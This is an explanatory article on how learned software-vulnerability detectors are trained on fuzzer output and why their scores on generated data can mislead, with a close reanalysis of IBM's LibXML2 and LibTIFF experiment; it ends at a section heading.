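# Testing learned vulnerability detectors on fuzzer-generated data and on exploits disclosed later

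## What is a learned vulnerability detector, and how does fuzzing supply its data?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read private data or take control of the machine it runs on. A learned vulnerability detector is a model trained on examples to flag inputs or code that expose such a flaw. The examples often come from an automatic process such as fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. Developers then tend to test the detector on more samples from the same process. A growing number of published experiments test whether a good score on those samples carries over to real attacks.

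### Three kinds of detector

An input classifier examines a file or message before a program reads it and predicts whether it will trigger a flaw in that program. In *Deep ahead-of-threat virtual patching* (2020), Copty, Kassis and colleagues at IBM Research built one for LibXML2, a library that parses XML documents, and another for LibTIFF, which handles TIFF images. Their neural network processes a file's bytes and its counts of certain short strings along separate paths, then merges the results into a probability that the file is malicious. It does not use the program's source code. The classifier serves as a "virtual patch", a filter that blocks dangerous inputs without fixing the flaw. This would help people who cannot repair the software in time, such as firewall operators or pacemaker manufacturers. The filter must classify each input within milliseconds, so the IBM group dropped some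 richer features that took too long to compute.

A function-level detector reads one function of source code and predicts whether it is vulnerable. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual construction. The model converts a function x into a list of numbers, then converts that list into an estimated probability that x is vulnerable. Training searches for the model parameters θ that make the known labels as likely as possible, by maximising the product of p(y | x, θ) over all pairs of a function x and its label y. Some models treat code as a sequence of tokens. Others use a graph, which can directly link the line that changes a variable to a distant line that uses it. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) treats the output as a way to rank functions or code changes for human review. A false alarm in this setting takes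 up some of a reviewer's time, whereas a false alarm from an input classifier blocks a legitimate file.

The function-level detector works on code that someone has already picked out, but a language model working as an agent has to find the relevant code itself. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that real vulnerabilities often span several functions and files. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic uses such an agent. Anthropic places a project and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asks the model to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, forms a guess, runs the program to confirm or reject it, and finally reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an input that demonstrates the flaw.

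Security teams and software maintainers receive these reports, and the volume can be a burden. In a pilot described by Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The agent also fits the phrase "trained on examples" only loosely, because Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Nobody can identify a labelled training set for it, as they can for the input classifier.

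### A fuzzing run, step by step

The IBM group made its training set with the fuzzer AFL, the predecessor of AFL++. The AFL++ documentation page *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes the fuzzing procedure.

The user first supplies seed files, such as a few small XML documents, which go into a queue. Valid seeds matter because random bytes often fail a program's first checks and never reach the code behind them (Saavedra, Rodhouse and colleagues, 2019, *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing*). The fuzzer takes a file from the queue, trims it as far as it can without changing the program's behaviour, and then mutates it. It flips bits, adds or subtracts small integers, overwrites bytes with preset numbers, inserts words from a dictionary (XML tags, for instance), applies several random edits in a row, or splices two files together.

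The fuzzer runs the program on each mutated file. AFL++'s documentation recommends a speed above 500 executions per second, or about 43 million a day, and most jobs run for days or weeks. During each execution, small probes compiled into the program record which branches it takes. If a file produces a transition between branches that no earlier file produced, AFL adds it to the queue for further mutation; otherwise AFL discards it. This coverage feedback lets blind mutation reach deep into a complicated parser. When a file makes the operating system kill the program with a fatal signal, the fuzzer saves that file in a folder of crashes.

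Many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array may keep running, so testers compile in a sanitizer, a set of checks that report such errors as the program runs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* page lists the errors one popular sanitizer catches, including reads and writes outside a block of memory and the use of memory that the program has already released. The sanitizer stops the program at the first error and prints the type of fault, the line of code and the history of the memory involved. Programs compiled with it typically run at half speed.

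The LLVM project states that AddressSanitizer produces no false alarms. Consistent with this, Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with an earlier model, and all 112 were real. The lack of a sanitizer error is much weaker evidence that code is free of bugs, because a program can break its own rules without accessing memory it should not. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports a test on 21 past logic bugs of this kind. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of them by reviewing the code as an agent, while fuzzing with the same model's help rediscovered none.

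A crash also identifies an input more reliably than it identifies a flaw. A program can keep running after it corrupts memory, so the crash may occur in a different place from the defect, as *Orion* (2025) notes. Crashes with the same cause can also look quite different, and ten thousand crashing files might come from three mistakes in the code.

### How a bug hunt turns into a training set

Supervised learning needs a label on every example, and labels usually take the most effort to get. A fuzzer has already run the program on every file it made, so the outcome can serve as the label. Copty and colleagues needed only two changes to AFL to collect training data this way. AFL normally keeps a file only if it reaches new code, but they made it keep the rest too, since a model needs many examples of each path through the program. They also made AFL save files that the program rejects, which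 AFL identifies by an error code on exit or a message on the error channel.

Each file is then labeled benign if the program processes it normally, error if the program rejects it, or malicious if it causes a crash or a sanitizer report. Labeling requires no manual inspection of the files or knowledge of the program's bugs. The group later merged the error and malicious classes, reasoning that blocking a file the program would reject anyway does no harm. This makes sense for a filter, but it changes what the label means. For LibXML2, rejected files far outnumbered all others, so a "malicious/error" file was far more likely to be malformed XML than an attack.

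The label also applies only to one release of one program. A file that crashes a 2008 release of LibXML2 may be harmless to a later one. The IBM experiment made use of this by training on old releases and testing on exploits disclosed years later.

### Artificial, partly artificial and real data

The examples for function-level detectors are pieces of code, and Chakraborty and colleagues sort the available datasets by how much of each is artificial. Juliet is the standard artificial dataset. According to *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026), it holds 64,099 small test cases that the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software wrote for testing static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The labels are dependable because the weakness in each sample was put there deliberately (Nong, Du and colleagues, *The Data Problem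 in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, 2026).

The Draper dataset contains functions from open-source projects. Static analyzers labeled them as vulnerable or not, so every false alarm from the analyzers became a wrong label. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) lists Juliet, a synthetic test suite, among Draper's sources, so some of the code is artificial too.

Devign, an example of real data, draws on past vulnerabilities and their fixes in the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, with labels that people assigned by hand. Such data is called real because its flaws come from actual software, but the share of vulnerable functions can still be unrealistic and the labels can be wrong. Lu and Lagaisse count 46% of Devign's 27,318 functions as vulnerable, a far higher share than in any working codebase. Larger real datasets such as BigVul take their labels from security fixes, so every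 function that a fix touched can be labeled vulnerable, including those that the developer changed for some other reason.

Fuzzer-generated files do not fit neatly into this scheme. An input classifier trained on them learns from artificial inputs, but the flaws those inputs trigger in LibXML2 or LibTIFF are real mistakes by the libraries' developers.

### From a flaw's introduction to its fix

A flaw can remain in a program for years before anyone reports it. Carlini and colleagues trace one in FFmpeg to code from 2003. A 2010 rewrite turned the mistake into a vulnerability, and neither human reviewers nor fuzzers found it before Mythos Preview did in 2026.

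According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, a researcher who discovers a flaw normally reports it to the vendor. An analyst then validates the report and ranks it against others, developers prepare and test a fix, the public learns of both the flaw and the fix, and users install the fix. Many findings stall along the way. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had received reports of 1,596 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had produced, and had merged 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Installation is also slow. Copty and colleagues cite an average of 100 to 120 days for companies to patch.

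Researchers most often date a vulnerability by its entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign each entry a unique identifier and publish its record, ideally when the vulnerability is first publicly disclosed. A CVE date therefore marks roughly when a flaw became public. The flaw may be a decade older, and its finder or an attacker may have known of it for months before that date.

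A CVE entry is also fairly weak evidence. Nong and colleagues illustrate this with a function that copies data into a 64-byte space using a length stated in the input, without checking it. The CVE entry shows that someone filed the flaw under a category, and the patch shows that a developer changed certain lines to address it. A proof of concept (PoC), here an input that states too great a length, shows that the overflow happens in the tested environment. Testing an input classifier on a disclosed vulnerability requires a PoC, because the classifier reads inputs. For a function-level detector, the patch is enough, because the function before the fix serves as the vulnerable sample and the function after it as the harmless one.

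### Reading the scores

Suppose an input classifier examines 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. A confusion matrix counts its right and wrong answers (the numbers are invented for the arithmetic):

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious files | 80 | 20 |
| 900 harmless files | 45 | 855 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, 80 / 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags, 45 / 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, 80 / 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 71%. Some papers also compute F1 for the harmless class, here 96%, and report the average of the two, which would be 84%. A reader who mistakes that average for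 the F1 on malicious files will overestimate the detector.

The base rate is the share of malicious files among all files examined, 10% in this example. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so changing the mix of files does not affect them, but it changes precision a great deal. With the same 80% recall and 5% false-positive rate, precision is 94% on a test set that is half malicious. If only one file in a thousand is malicious, 100,000 files contain 100 malicious ones. The detector catches 80 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so precision falls below 2%. Accuracy barely reflects this difference, and at that base rate a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

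All these figures depend on a cut-off, since the model outputs a probability and someone has to choose the value above which a file is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every cut-off, and the area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a random malicious file receives a higher score than a random harmless one. For example, if two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious file scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

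Some of these numbers cannot be calculated outside a prepared test set. Anthropic had reviewers, mostly outside security firms, assess 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in open-source software. Of these, 1,587 were valid, a precision of 90.6%. Calculating recall would require counting all the vulnerabilities in those projects, including the ones nobody has found.

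## Why can a high score on fuzzer-generated test data mislead?

Held-out generated data comes from the same fuzzer as the training data, while the files a detector meets in use come from ordinary people, other programs and attackers. A test score therefore estimates one quantity, and the user cares about another. Let G(x, y) be the probability that the generating process produces a file x with label y, and let U(x, y) be the probability that the same pair turns up in use. Let L(f(x), y) equal 1 if the detector f gets the file wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The two expected errors are

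error on generated data = Σ G(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

error in use = Σ U(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

with each sum running over all possible files and labels. The detector is the same in both lines, and only the weights on its mistakes differ.

A detector's error rate on a held-out set of generated files is a good estimate of its error rate on generated data. If the true error rate is 10% and the test set holds 10,000 independent files, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. A million files would reduce that to 0.03 points, but the estimate would still apply only to files from that generator.

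The two errors are equal if G and U are the same distribution, or if the detector makes mistakes equally often on every kind of file, because then the mix of kinds doesn't matter. Otherwise, a tester who knows the mix of kinds in use can measure the error on each kind separately and weight the results by that mix. This works only for kinds that the fuzzer produces, and only if the generated examples are about as hard as the real ones.

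### An invented example with two families

Suppose that the inputs that trigger flaws in some library fall into two families. All the numbers here are made up.

| | Share of generated crashes | Share of later exploits | Detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy family | 99% | 40% | 95% |
| Hard family | 1% | 60% | 20% |

In both tests, the detector catches 95% of one family and 20% of the other. The first family makes up 99% of the generated crashes, so recall there is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 94%. It makes up only 40% of the later exploits, so recall falls to 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 20%, or 50%.

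The score on generated crashes is also a poor guide for choosing between detectors. Raising recall on the hard family from 20% to 80% would add 36 points to recall on the exploits but only 0.6 points on the generated crashes, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. Another detector that catches 96% of the easy family and none of the hard one would look slightly better, with 95% recall on generated crashes, but would catch only 38% of the exploits.

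### Siblings in both training and test sets

Because AFL mutates earlier files, a crashing input tends to have many near-copies. In *GPTrace*, Herter and Açilan (2025) studied more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, caused by only 50 bugs, or about 6,000 inputs per bug on average. If a developer shuffles such a collection and sets a fifth of it aside for testing, nearly every bug will have files in both the training and test sets. The test will then mostly measure whether the model recognises bugs it has already seen. The 60,000 test files are also far from independent, since they trigger at most 50 different bugs.

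Copty and colleagues at IBM changed AFL to keep files that followed already known paths, which increased the number of siblings. They split the files into training and test sets by when the fuzzer created them, because with a random split the test files could closely resemble the training files.

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines the effect of near-copies in a neighbouring field, using classifiers that read a malicious program as an image. On the published splits of two benchmarks, accuracy was about 16 and 22 points higher on test images with a near-duplicate in the training set than on the other test images. On a third benchmark, the difference was under 2 points and within the margin of error. Near-copies may not explain all of the two larger gaps, since a type of malware that produces many near-identical images may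 simply be easier to recognise.

Removing the copies gives a more direct comparison. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani, 2026) did this for models that look for passwords and keys left in source code. The correlation between one neural network's predictions and the true labels fell from 0.92 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) instead added growing portions of the test set to the training data of function-level detectors, and their F1 rose almost in proportion to the amount leaked. A mutated sibling probably helps a model less than an exact copy does.

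One remedy is to divide the seed files before fuzzing starts. *Not all bytes are equal* (2017), which trains a model to predict which parts of a file are worth mutating, used half the seeds to produce training data and the other half for testing. Siblings can also be traced after fuzzing because AFL writes each queued file's parent into its name, as *Provenance and Pseudo-Provenance for Seeded Learning-Based Automated Test Generation* (2017) explains, although a file spliced from two parents belongs to both. Separating seeds removes many near-copies, but it doesn't ensure that the test contains any new flaw, because two unrelated seeds can lead a fuzzer to the same bug.

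### Flaws that the fuzzer never triggers

A fuzzer can label a file malicious only if that file triggers a bug during the run. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) ran 13 fuzzers on seven programs from the Magma benchmark, which had reintroduced 112 publicly known bugs into them. With ten 48-hour trials each, the fuzzers together triggered 43 of the bugs. The other 69 would have contributed no malicious examples to a training set.

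The fuzzers missed bugs for different reasons in different programs. In LibXML2, one of the two libraries in the IBM experiment, they never reached the code containing many of the missed bugs. In the PDF library Poppler, they often ran the faulty code without meeting the precise conditions that make it fail. The count of 43 is also a best case, because Magma reports a bug whenever its conditions are met, as a perfect sanitizer would. A real sanitizer might have missed some of them.

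Longer fuzzing does not necessarily help. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 vulnerabilities that a researcher found in the media framework GStreamer in December 2024. GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, for seven years, but the fuzzers reached only about 19% of its code. To stay fast, fuzzers also cap the size of each input and the time they allow for it, so they miss flaws that need very large files or long runs. One LibXML2 vulnerability disclosed in 2022 requires an input of more than 2 GB, but the fuzzer AFL usually caps inputs at 1 MB.

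Some of these gaps are closing. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) examined 337 changes to 12 open-source projects and found that a fuzzer could reach, on average, about 32% of the affected code. The main obstacle was the harness, the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. With the projects' newer harnesses, the fuzzer could typically reach almost all of the affected code. Reaching a line isn't enough to trigger its flaw, as the Poppler example shows, but the distance between G and U clearly depends on how much work has gone into the fuzzing setup.

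A flaw that the fuzzer never triggers has zero weight in G, so reweighting the test results cannot recover the detector's recall on that flaw. The training data may even bias the detector against flagging it, since files that come close to triggering the flaw are labeled "benign".

### What a crash label leaves out and lets in

An attack can succeed without a crash. *Anota* (Wang, Görz and colleagues, 2025) compared existing sanitizers with a list of the 40 most dangerous types of software weakness and classed 27 as business logic vulnerabilities, which sanitizers largely fail to detect. A missing permission check is a typical case, because a sanitizer has no information about who should have access to what. Another is CVE-2023-24329, a flaw that makes Python's standard library misread certain malformed web addresses, so that a blocked address can get past a program's filter. A fuzzer might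 well generate such an address, but the program would process it normally and the label would be "benign".

This gap matters a great deal for web applications, where an input classifier trained on crashes would have almost nothing to learn from, but less for an XML or TIFF parser written in C, where memory errors are a major danger.

The label also covers crashes that are of little use to an attacker. According to *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), OSS-Fuzz marked 21% of the bugs it found as security-related. Some of the rest were false alarms, such as a run that exceeded a badly chosen time limit. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 of the service's bugs and found problems with timeouts, exhausted memory and "flaky" bugs, which do not fail on every run. The same file can therefore receive different labels on different runs. The study also found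 that people rarely file CVEs for the security flaws that fuzzers find, so the CVE catalogue is not simply a later sample of the same bugs.

A faulty harness can produce crashes that no user of the library would ever see. *FuzzAgent* (2026), which presents a tool that fuzzes libraries automatically, reports 1,098 crashes from five day-long runs on 20 libraries. After automatic filtering of duplicates and harness errors, and then a manual review, 102 genuine bugs remained. PromeFuzz, a competing tool that also fuzzes libraries automatically, kept 316 candidates after its own filtering, and reviewers judged one to be genuine. A classifier trained on unfiltered crashes like these would learn to block files that are harmless to the real program.

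A genuine, repeatable crash does not show whether an attacker could do more than crash the program. *CAROL* (2026) reports 120 previously unknown defects that crash ordinary builds of five programs every time, but does not say how many are exploitable. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash that Mythos Preview could produce from each of roughly 7,000 entry points into OSS-Fuzz projects. The model reached the two mildest of five severity levels 595 times and took complete control of the program on ten targets. Ten is a minimum, because it reflects one model's results from a single run per entry point. The same group judged that the FFmpeg flaw that fuzzers had missed since 2010 would be hard to turn into a working attack, so a flaw that fuzzers miss is not necessarily important either.

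How much this matters depends on what the user wants to prevent. The crash label is nearly right for the operator of a server that must stay up, because any file that reliably crashes the server is an attack. But it only roughly identifies the attacks that matter to someone worried about stolen data.

### Balanced classes

Copty and colleagues randomly discarded files from the larger class until half of their LibXML2 examples were benign and half malicious or rejected. This prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the commoner answer, but it also changes the meaning of the error rate. On a balanced set,

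error = ½ × miss rate + ½ × false-positive rate

whereas in use, with a base rate b,

error = b × miss rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate.

When attacks are rare, the balanced test gives false alarms far too little weight. A detector can therefore score higher than another on this test by catching more attacks, yet make more mistakes in use.

A tester could correct for this if the false-positive rate carried over to real files, but it may not. The fuzzer's harmless files are also products of random edits, so they may look quite unlike the documents that people write or the images that cameras save. Changing the proportions of the two classes does not make the harmless files more realistic.

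### Traces of the generator

A model may also succeed by recognising how an example was made. Some of the strings that the IBM classifier counts came from the fuzzer. Whenever a mutation succeeded, Copty and colleagues saved the inserted text as a string to count, because such strings often reveal features that the program accepts but its specification omits. This gave about 200 new strings for LibXML2. However, if malicious files tend to have gone through more rounds of mutation than benign ones, a model could use the counts to predict the label without learning anything about the flaw. Its score on files from the same fuzzer would not show whether it had learned to recognise the flaw or the extra mutations.

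The risk is clearer when harmful and harmless examples come from different sources. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) trained a classifier for V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, on 190 public PoCs that caused crashes and on harmless programs from V8's official test suite. The paper chose test-suite programs because they are also complicated, so the classifier could not succeed just by flagging complicated code. But researchers who write PoCs and engineers who maintain a test suite probably have different habits, and the classifier could also use any consistent difference in style to separate the two classes.

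Artificial source code raises a similar concern. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) notes that samples from SARD, a US government collection of test programs, tend to follow templates and may therefore encourage memorisation. It does not measure this effect separately.

Even on a careful benchmark, a detector can score higher partly because its training data came from the same generator as some of the test data. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, built a manually checked test set after finding that function-level detectors could lose a third of their score on independent data. Where real examples of a weakness were too scarce, a system of language-model agents wrote more. The same system then wrote extra training data, and the score on the test set rose from 0.767 to 0.874. No function appeared in both sets,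 and the extra data may well have taught the detector something useful about rare weaknesses. But part of the gain could also have come from learning how those agents write code, and the overall score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Scores above 0.9 in the 2019 review

High scores were common in early work that combined fuzzing with machine learning. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 29 papers in *A systematic review of fuzzing based on machine learning techniques*. Among the papers that reported these measures, accuracy was above 0.9, precision was above 0.92, and recall ranged from 0.6 to 0.98. Wang, Jia and colleagues concluded that the models had reasonable predictive power.

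However, those figures were the best that each paper reported. ExploitMeter, which predicts whether software is exploitable, reached 1.0 for both accuracy and precision in its best configuration, but its averages were 0.9 for accuracy, about 0.4 for precision and 0.2 for recall. If a single detector had those average scores, roughly 9% of its cases would be positive, and it could have reached 91% accuracy by never flagging anything.

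Many of the models also served a different purpose from an input classifier. Some predicted whether a file would reach new code, which helps choose what the fuzzer runs next. Testing these models on the fuzzer's own files is appropriate, because they will keep receiving files from that fuzzer. The scores mislead only when someone reads them as evidence about attacks from elsewhere. The review also criticized the field's lack of a shared benchmark and the imbalance in much of its training data.

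### Testing on another fuzzer's crashes

If a detector has learned patterns specific to one fuzzer, its score should fall when the test crashes come from a different one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) found only a small fall, though in a setting some way from software security. It compared five fuzzers and plain random testing on agents that learn to act by trial and reward. The fuzzers vary the starting conditions of a simulation, and a "crash" is a failure at the task. In the monitoring experiment, the agent controlled a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, and a crash meant that the robot fell within 300 steps.

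The group trained six monitors, one on the crashes from each method, to recognise an approaching fall from 25 steps of the robot's observations and actions. They then tested each monitor on the crashes from the other five methods. Accuracy across methods ranged from 93.17% to 100%, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 5.16%. Since 30% of the examples were crashes, always predicting "normal" would have been about 70% accurate.

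This is evidence that models trained on generated failures learn more than the generator's quirks. The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so near-copies probably don't explain the result. A monitor that relied on one fuzzer's peculiarities should have done much worse on the others.

Accuracy understates the loss, though. The monitor trained on random testing had 100% accuracy on test data from that method and 93.17% on data from a fuzzer called CureFuzz. Its false-positive rate on the CureFuzz data was 0.24%, so almost all of its mistakes were missed crashes. If 30% of the test examples were crashes, its recall (the share of crashes it caught) fell from 100% to about 78%.

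Testing across fuzzers also cannot expose a weakness that all the fuzzers share. Every method in this experiment used the same agent, simulator, pool of starting conditions and definition of a crash. The crash examples covered the last 25 steps before a fall, while the normal examples came from random points in successful runs. A robot that is already toppling may be easy to tell from one that is walking, whichever fuzzer chose the terrain. Crashes also made up 30% of the examples, far above the agent's natural failure rate of 1.6%.

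Results on a different task in the same study were much less consistent. Kang and colleagues retrained the agent on one fuzzer's crashes and checked whether the other fuzzers then found fewer. After retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 47.8% more crashes. Crashes from different fuzzers evidently had enough in common for a monitor to recognise them, but often not enough for retraining on one fuzzer's crashes to reduce the number found by another.

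Transfer is likely to be weaker for software flaws than for robot falls. Falls develop in physically similar ways, and the monitor observes the robot as this happens. An input classifier has to classify a file before the program runs, and two flaws in the same library may have nothing in common that is visible in the files that trigger them. One might depend on a single number in a header and the other on how deeply the elements are nested. A monitor that tracked the program's memory while it ran would be more like the robot experiment.

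Software fuzzers also tend to find the same bugs. In the comparison by Hassler and colleagues, AFL++ triggered 37 of the 43 bugs that the 13 fuzzers found in total, and a quarter of the 43 were found by all 13. If a classifier were trained on AFL++'s crashes and tested on those of the other 12 fuzzers, most of the bugs in the test data would also be in the training data. A high score would suggest that the classifier had learned more than AFL++'s style of mutation, but it would not measure how well the classifier detects the 69 bugs that every fuzzer missed.

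## How did a detector trained on old releases do on exploits disclosed years later?

Copty and colleagues at IBM wanted to block harmful files before anyone had found the flaws those files exploit. A conventional virtual patch is a rule that an analyst writes by hand for a known flaw, so it always comes after the discovery. They instead trained input classifiers on fuzzing data from a 2008 release of LibXML2 and a 2004 release of LibTIFF, then tested them on mutated exploits for flaws disclosed between 2015 and 2017. They report accuracies of 91.3% for LibXML2 and 93.7% for LibTIFF.

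Both figures are higher than the classifiers' accuracy on held-out generated data. This is surprising, since detectors usually do worse on data from a new source. The classifiers were worse in one respect, as they flagged harmless files far more often.

### Training on the old releases

The group ran AFL with AddressSanitizer for three days on testReader, a small program in LibXML2 2.6.32 that parses XML files. AFL started from the library's test files and a dictionary of XML tokens, and produced several million files labeled benign, error or malicious. The group merged the error and malicious classes, then discarded files until the two remaining classes were equal in size, which left about 600,000 training files and 150,000 evaluation files. For LibTIFF 3.7.1, the group used tiffdump, a utility that prints a TIFF file's directory, and ended up with about 300,000 training files and 1.1 million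 evaluation files.

The neural network has around five million parameters. In the path that reads the file's bytes, convolutional layers pick out short patterns, and a recurrent layer then tracks their order. Copty and colleagues report that this path worked well alone and that the token counts improved its accuracy, but they give no separate scores.

The byte path took at most 500 numbers, which could matter a great deal for long files. One of the later test flaws, CVE-2016-1838, came from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities. *Heap-based buffer overread in xmlParserPrintFileContextInternal* (Jurczyk, 2015) includes a 10 KB file that triggers it. If each number represents one byte, the byte path would receive about a twentieth of that file. The rest would affect the prediction only through the token counts, which don't record where in the file a token occurs.

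### A time barrier inside the fuzzing run

The group split its generated data at the point when AFL had found 99% of its unique paths through the program, then trained on the earlier files and tested on the later ones. This simulates a defender who trains on everything found so far while others keep searching the same program.

Few of the evaluation files followed new paths, because AFL finds most of its unique paths early and then produces huge numbers of files that repeat them. The LibTIFF evaluation set was more than three times the size of the training set but had only 1% of the unique paths, so most of its files must have followed paths that AFL had found before the barrier.

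Copty and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation is "highly dependent on data generation", and they designed the exploit test to get around the problem.

### Six exploits and their mutated copies

The IBM group downloaded PoC files for six CVEs from the Exploit Database, a public archive. Three concern LibXML2 and became public between May 2015 and February 2016, at least seven years after the 2008 training release. The other three concern LibTIFF and became public in May and June 2017, more than twelve years after its training release. The group dates CVE-2016-1838, one of the LibXML2 flaws, to February 2016, but Jurczyk's report was already public in November 2015, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-1838* (2016) gives a publication date of 20 May 2016. These differences of a few months don't matter because the training release is so much older.

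Six files are too few for a meaningful error rate, so the group enlarged the test set by mutation. It downloaded harmless XML files from Wikipedia's database and harmless sample TIFF files from FileFormat.info. AFL then mutated these files together with the PoCs and ran each result on a late, still vulnerable release of the library to label it. For LibXML2, this produced about 20,000 benign, 33,000 error and 107,000 malicious files. The group merged the error and malicious files and cut them to about 20,000. For LibTIFF, it reports about 10,000 benign, no error and 18,000 malicious files, and it cut the malicious files to about 10,000.

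The 2018 experiment used mutated exploits only for testing, whereas an earlier IBM design used them for training. *Method, system and product for using a predictive model* (Copty, Jarrous and colleagues, 2019), a patent filed in February 2017, describes mutating a known exploit, labeling each variant by running it, and training a classifier on the results. Such a classifier protects against a flaw that someone has already found.

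Before that test, the group ran all its training files on the last vulnerable version of each library and confirmed that none exposed a vulnerability. This meant AFL had not already found a working exploit for any of the six flaws. If it had, the experiment would have tested the detector on familiar attacks.

The check also covers exploits that could have entered the training data through AFL's starting files. For LibXML2, those files came from the library's test collection, and Copty and colleagues do not specify which release's collection they used. After Jurczyk's report, a developer added the triggering file to a proposed fix as a regression test, which guards against the return of an old bug. If a later collection had brought that PoC into the training data, it would have failed on version 2.9.3 and the check would have exposed it. The check does not rule out training files that closely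 resemble an exploit without triggering the flaw.

### Higher accuracy with more false alarms

Copty and colleagues published a confusion matrix for each of the four evaluations. The table gives the AUCs they reported and rates recalculated from those matrices.

| | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibXML2, generated data | 89.7% | 4.6% | 84.0% | 95% |
| LibXML2, mutated exploits | 91.4% | 17.0% | 99.99% | 83% |
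| LibTIFF, generated data | 86.9% | 2.1% | 75.8% | 98% |
| LibTIFF, mutated exploits | 93.8% | 5.8% | 93.4% | 96% |

Three of these accuracies differ slightly from the published ones. The published accuracy for LibTIFF on generated data is 86.6%, and the two exploit figures, 91.3% and 93.7%, seem to be rounded down.

On the exploit test, the LibXML2 classifier missed one of 18,298 malicious or rejected files, but it flagged 3,192 of 18,814 harmless files, or about one in six. Recall rose by 16.0 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 12.4. With equal numbers of files in each class, those changes would raise accuracy by half their difference, or about 1.8 points. The actual rise was 1.7 because the exploit set is not perfectly balanced. For LibTIFF, recall rose by 17.6 points and the false-positive rate by only 3.7, and accuracy rose by about 7 points.

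The improvement therefore depends on how common malicious files are. If one file in a hundred is malicious, the LibXML2 error rates from the generated data give an accuracy of 95.3%, while those from the exploit test give 83.2%. The exploit test's rates give the higher accuracy only if more than about 44% of files are malicious, or about 17% for LibTIFF. A firewall would normally see a far smaller share than either.

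The AUC could fall while accuracy rose because only accuracy depends on the chosen cut-off. A classifier can rank files less well on a new test set and still be more accurate if the cut-off suits that set better.

Something like this probably happened with LibTIFF. On a balanced set, an AUC of 98% means that some cut-off gives an accuracy of at least 88%, but the cut-off in use gave 86.9%. It was too strict for the generated data, where it missed a quarter of the malicious and rejected files and raised few false alarms. On the exploit set, the classifier ranked files slightly less well, but the cut-off was closer to the best one. Part of the rise in accuracy may therefore be unrelated to how well the classifier recognises exploits.

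### The jump in the LibXML2 curve

The LibXML2 classifier has a more serious problem, visible in its ROC curve. On the exploit test, it flagged harmless files first as the cut-off fell from its strictest setting, whereas a good classifier flags malicious files first. Copty and colleagues describe a drastic jump in the curve at a false-positive rate of about 17%.

In the confusion matrix, recall is almost 100% at a false-positive rate of 17%. The area under the curve from that point rightward is about 0.83, which is already the whole reported AUC of 83%. The curve must therefore stay close to zero until just before 17% and then jump to almost 100%. This means that about a sixth of the harmless files received higher scores than nearly all the exploit variants.

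A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this. On generated data, the classifier caught 84% of the malicious and rejected files with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. On the exploit test, a cut-off strict enough to give the same false-positive rate would have caught fewer than one in ten malicious files. An operator would have had to accept that or block one harmless file in six.

A jump this steep also means that almost all the malicious and rejected files had nearly the same score, as they would if they were near-copies of a few originals. Copty and colleagues attribute the jump to the difficulty of building a good evaluation set from a small number of CVE examples, which is consistent with this. But the close grouping also makes the 99.99% recall less convincing, because recall would have been close to zero if the group had scored slightly lower, below the cut-off.

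### Three flaws per library

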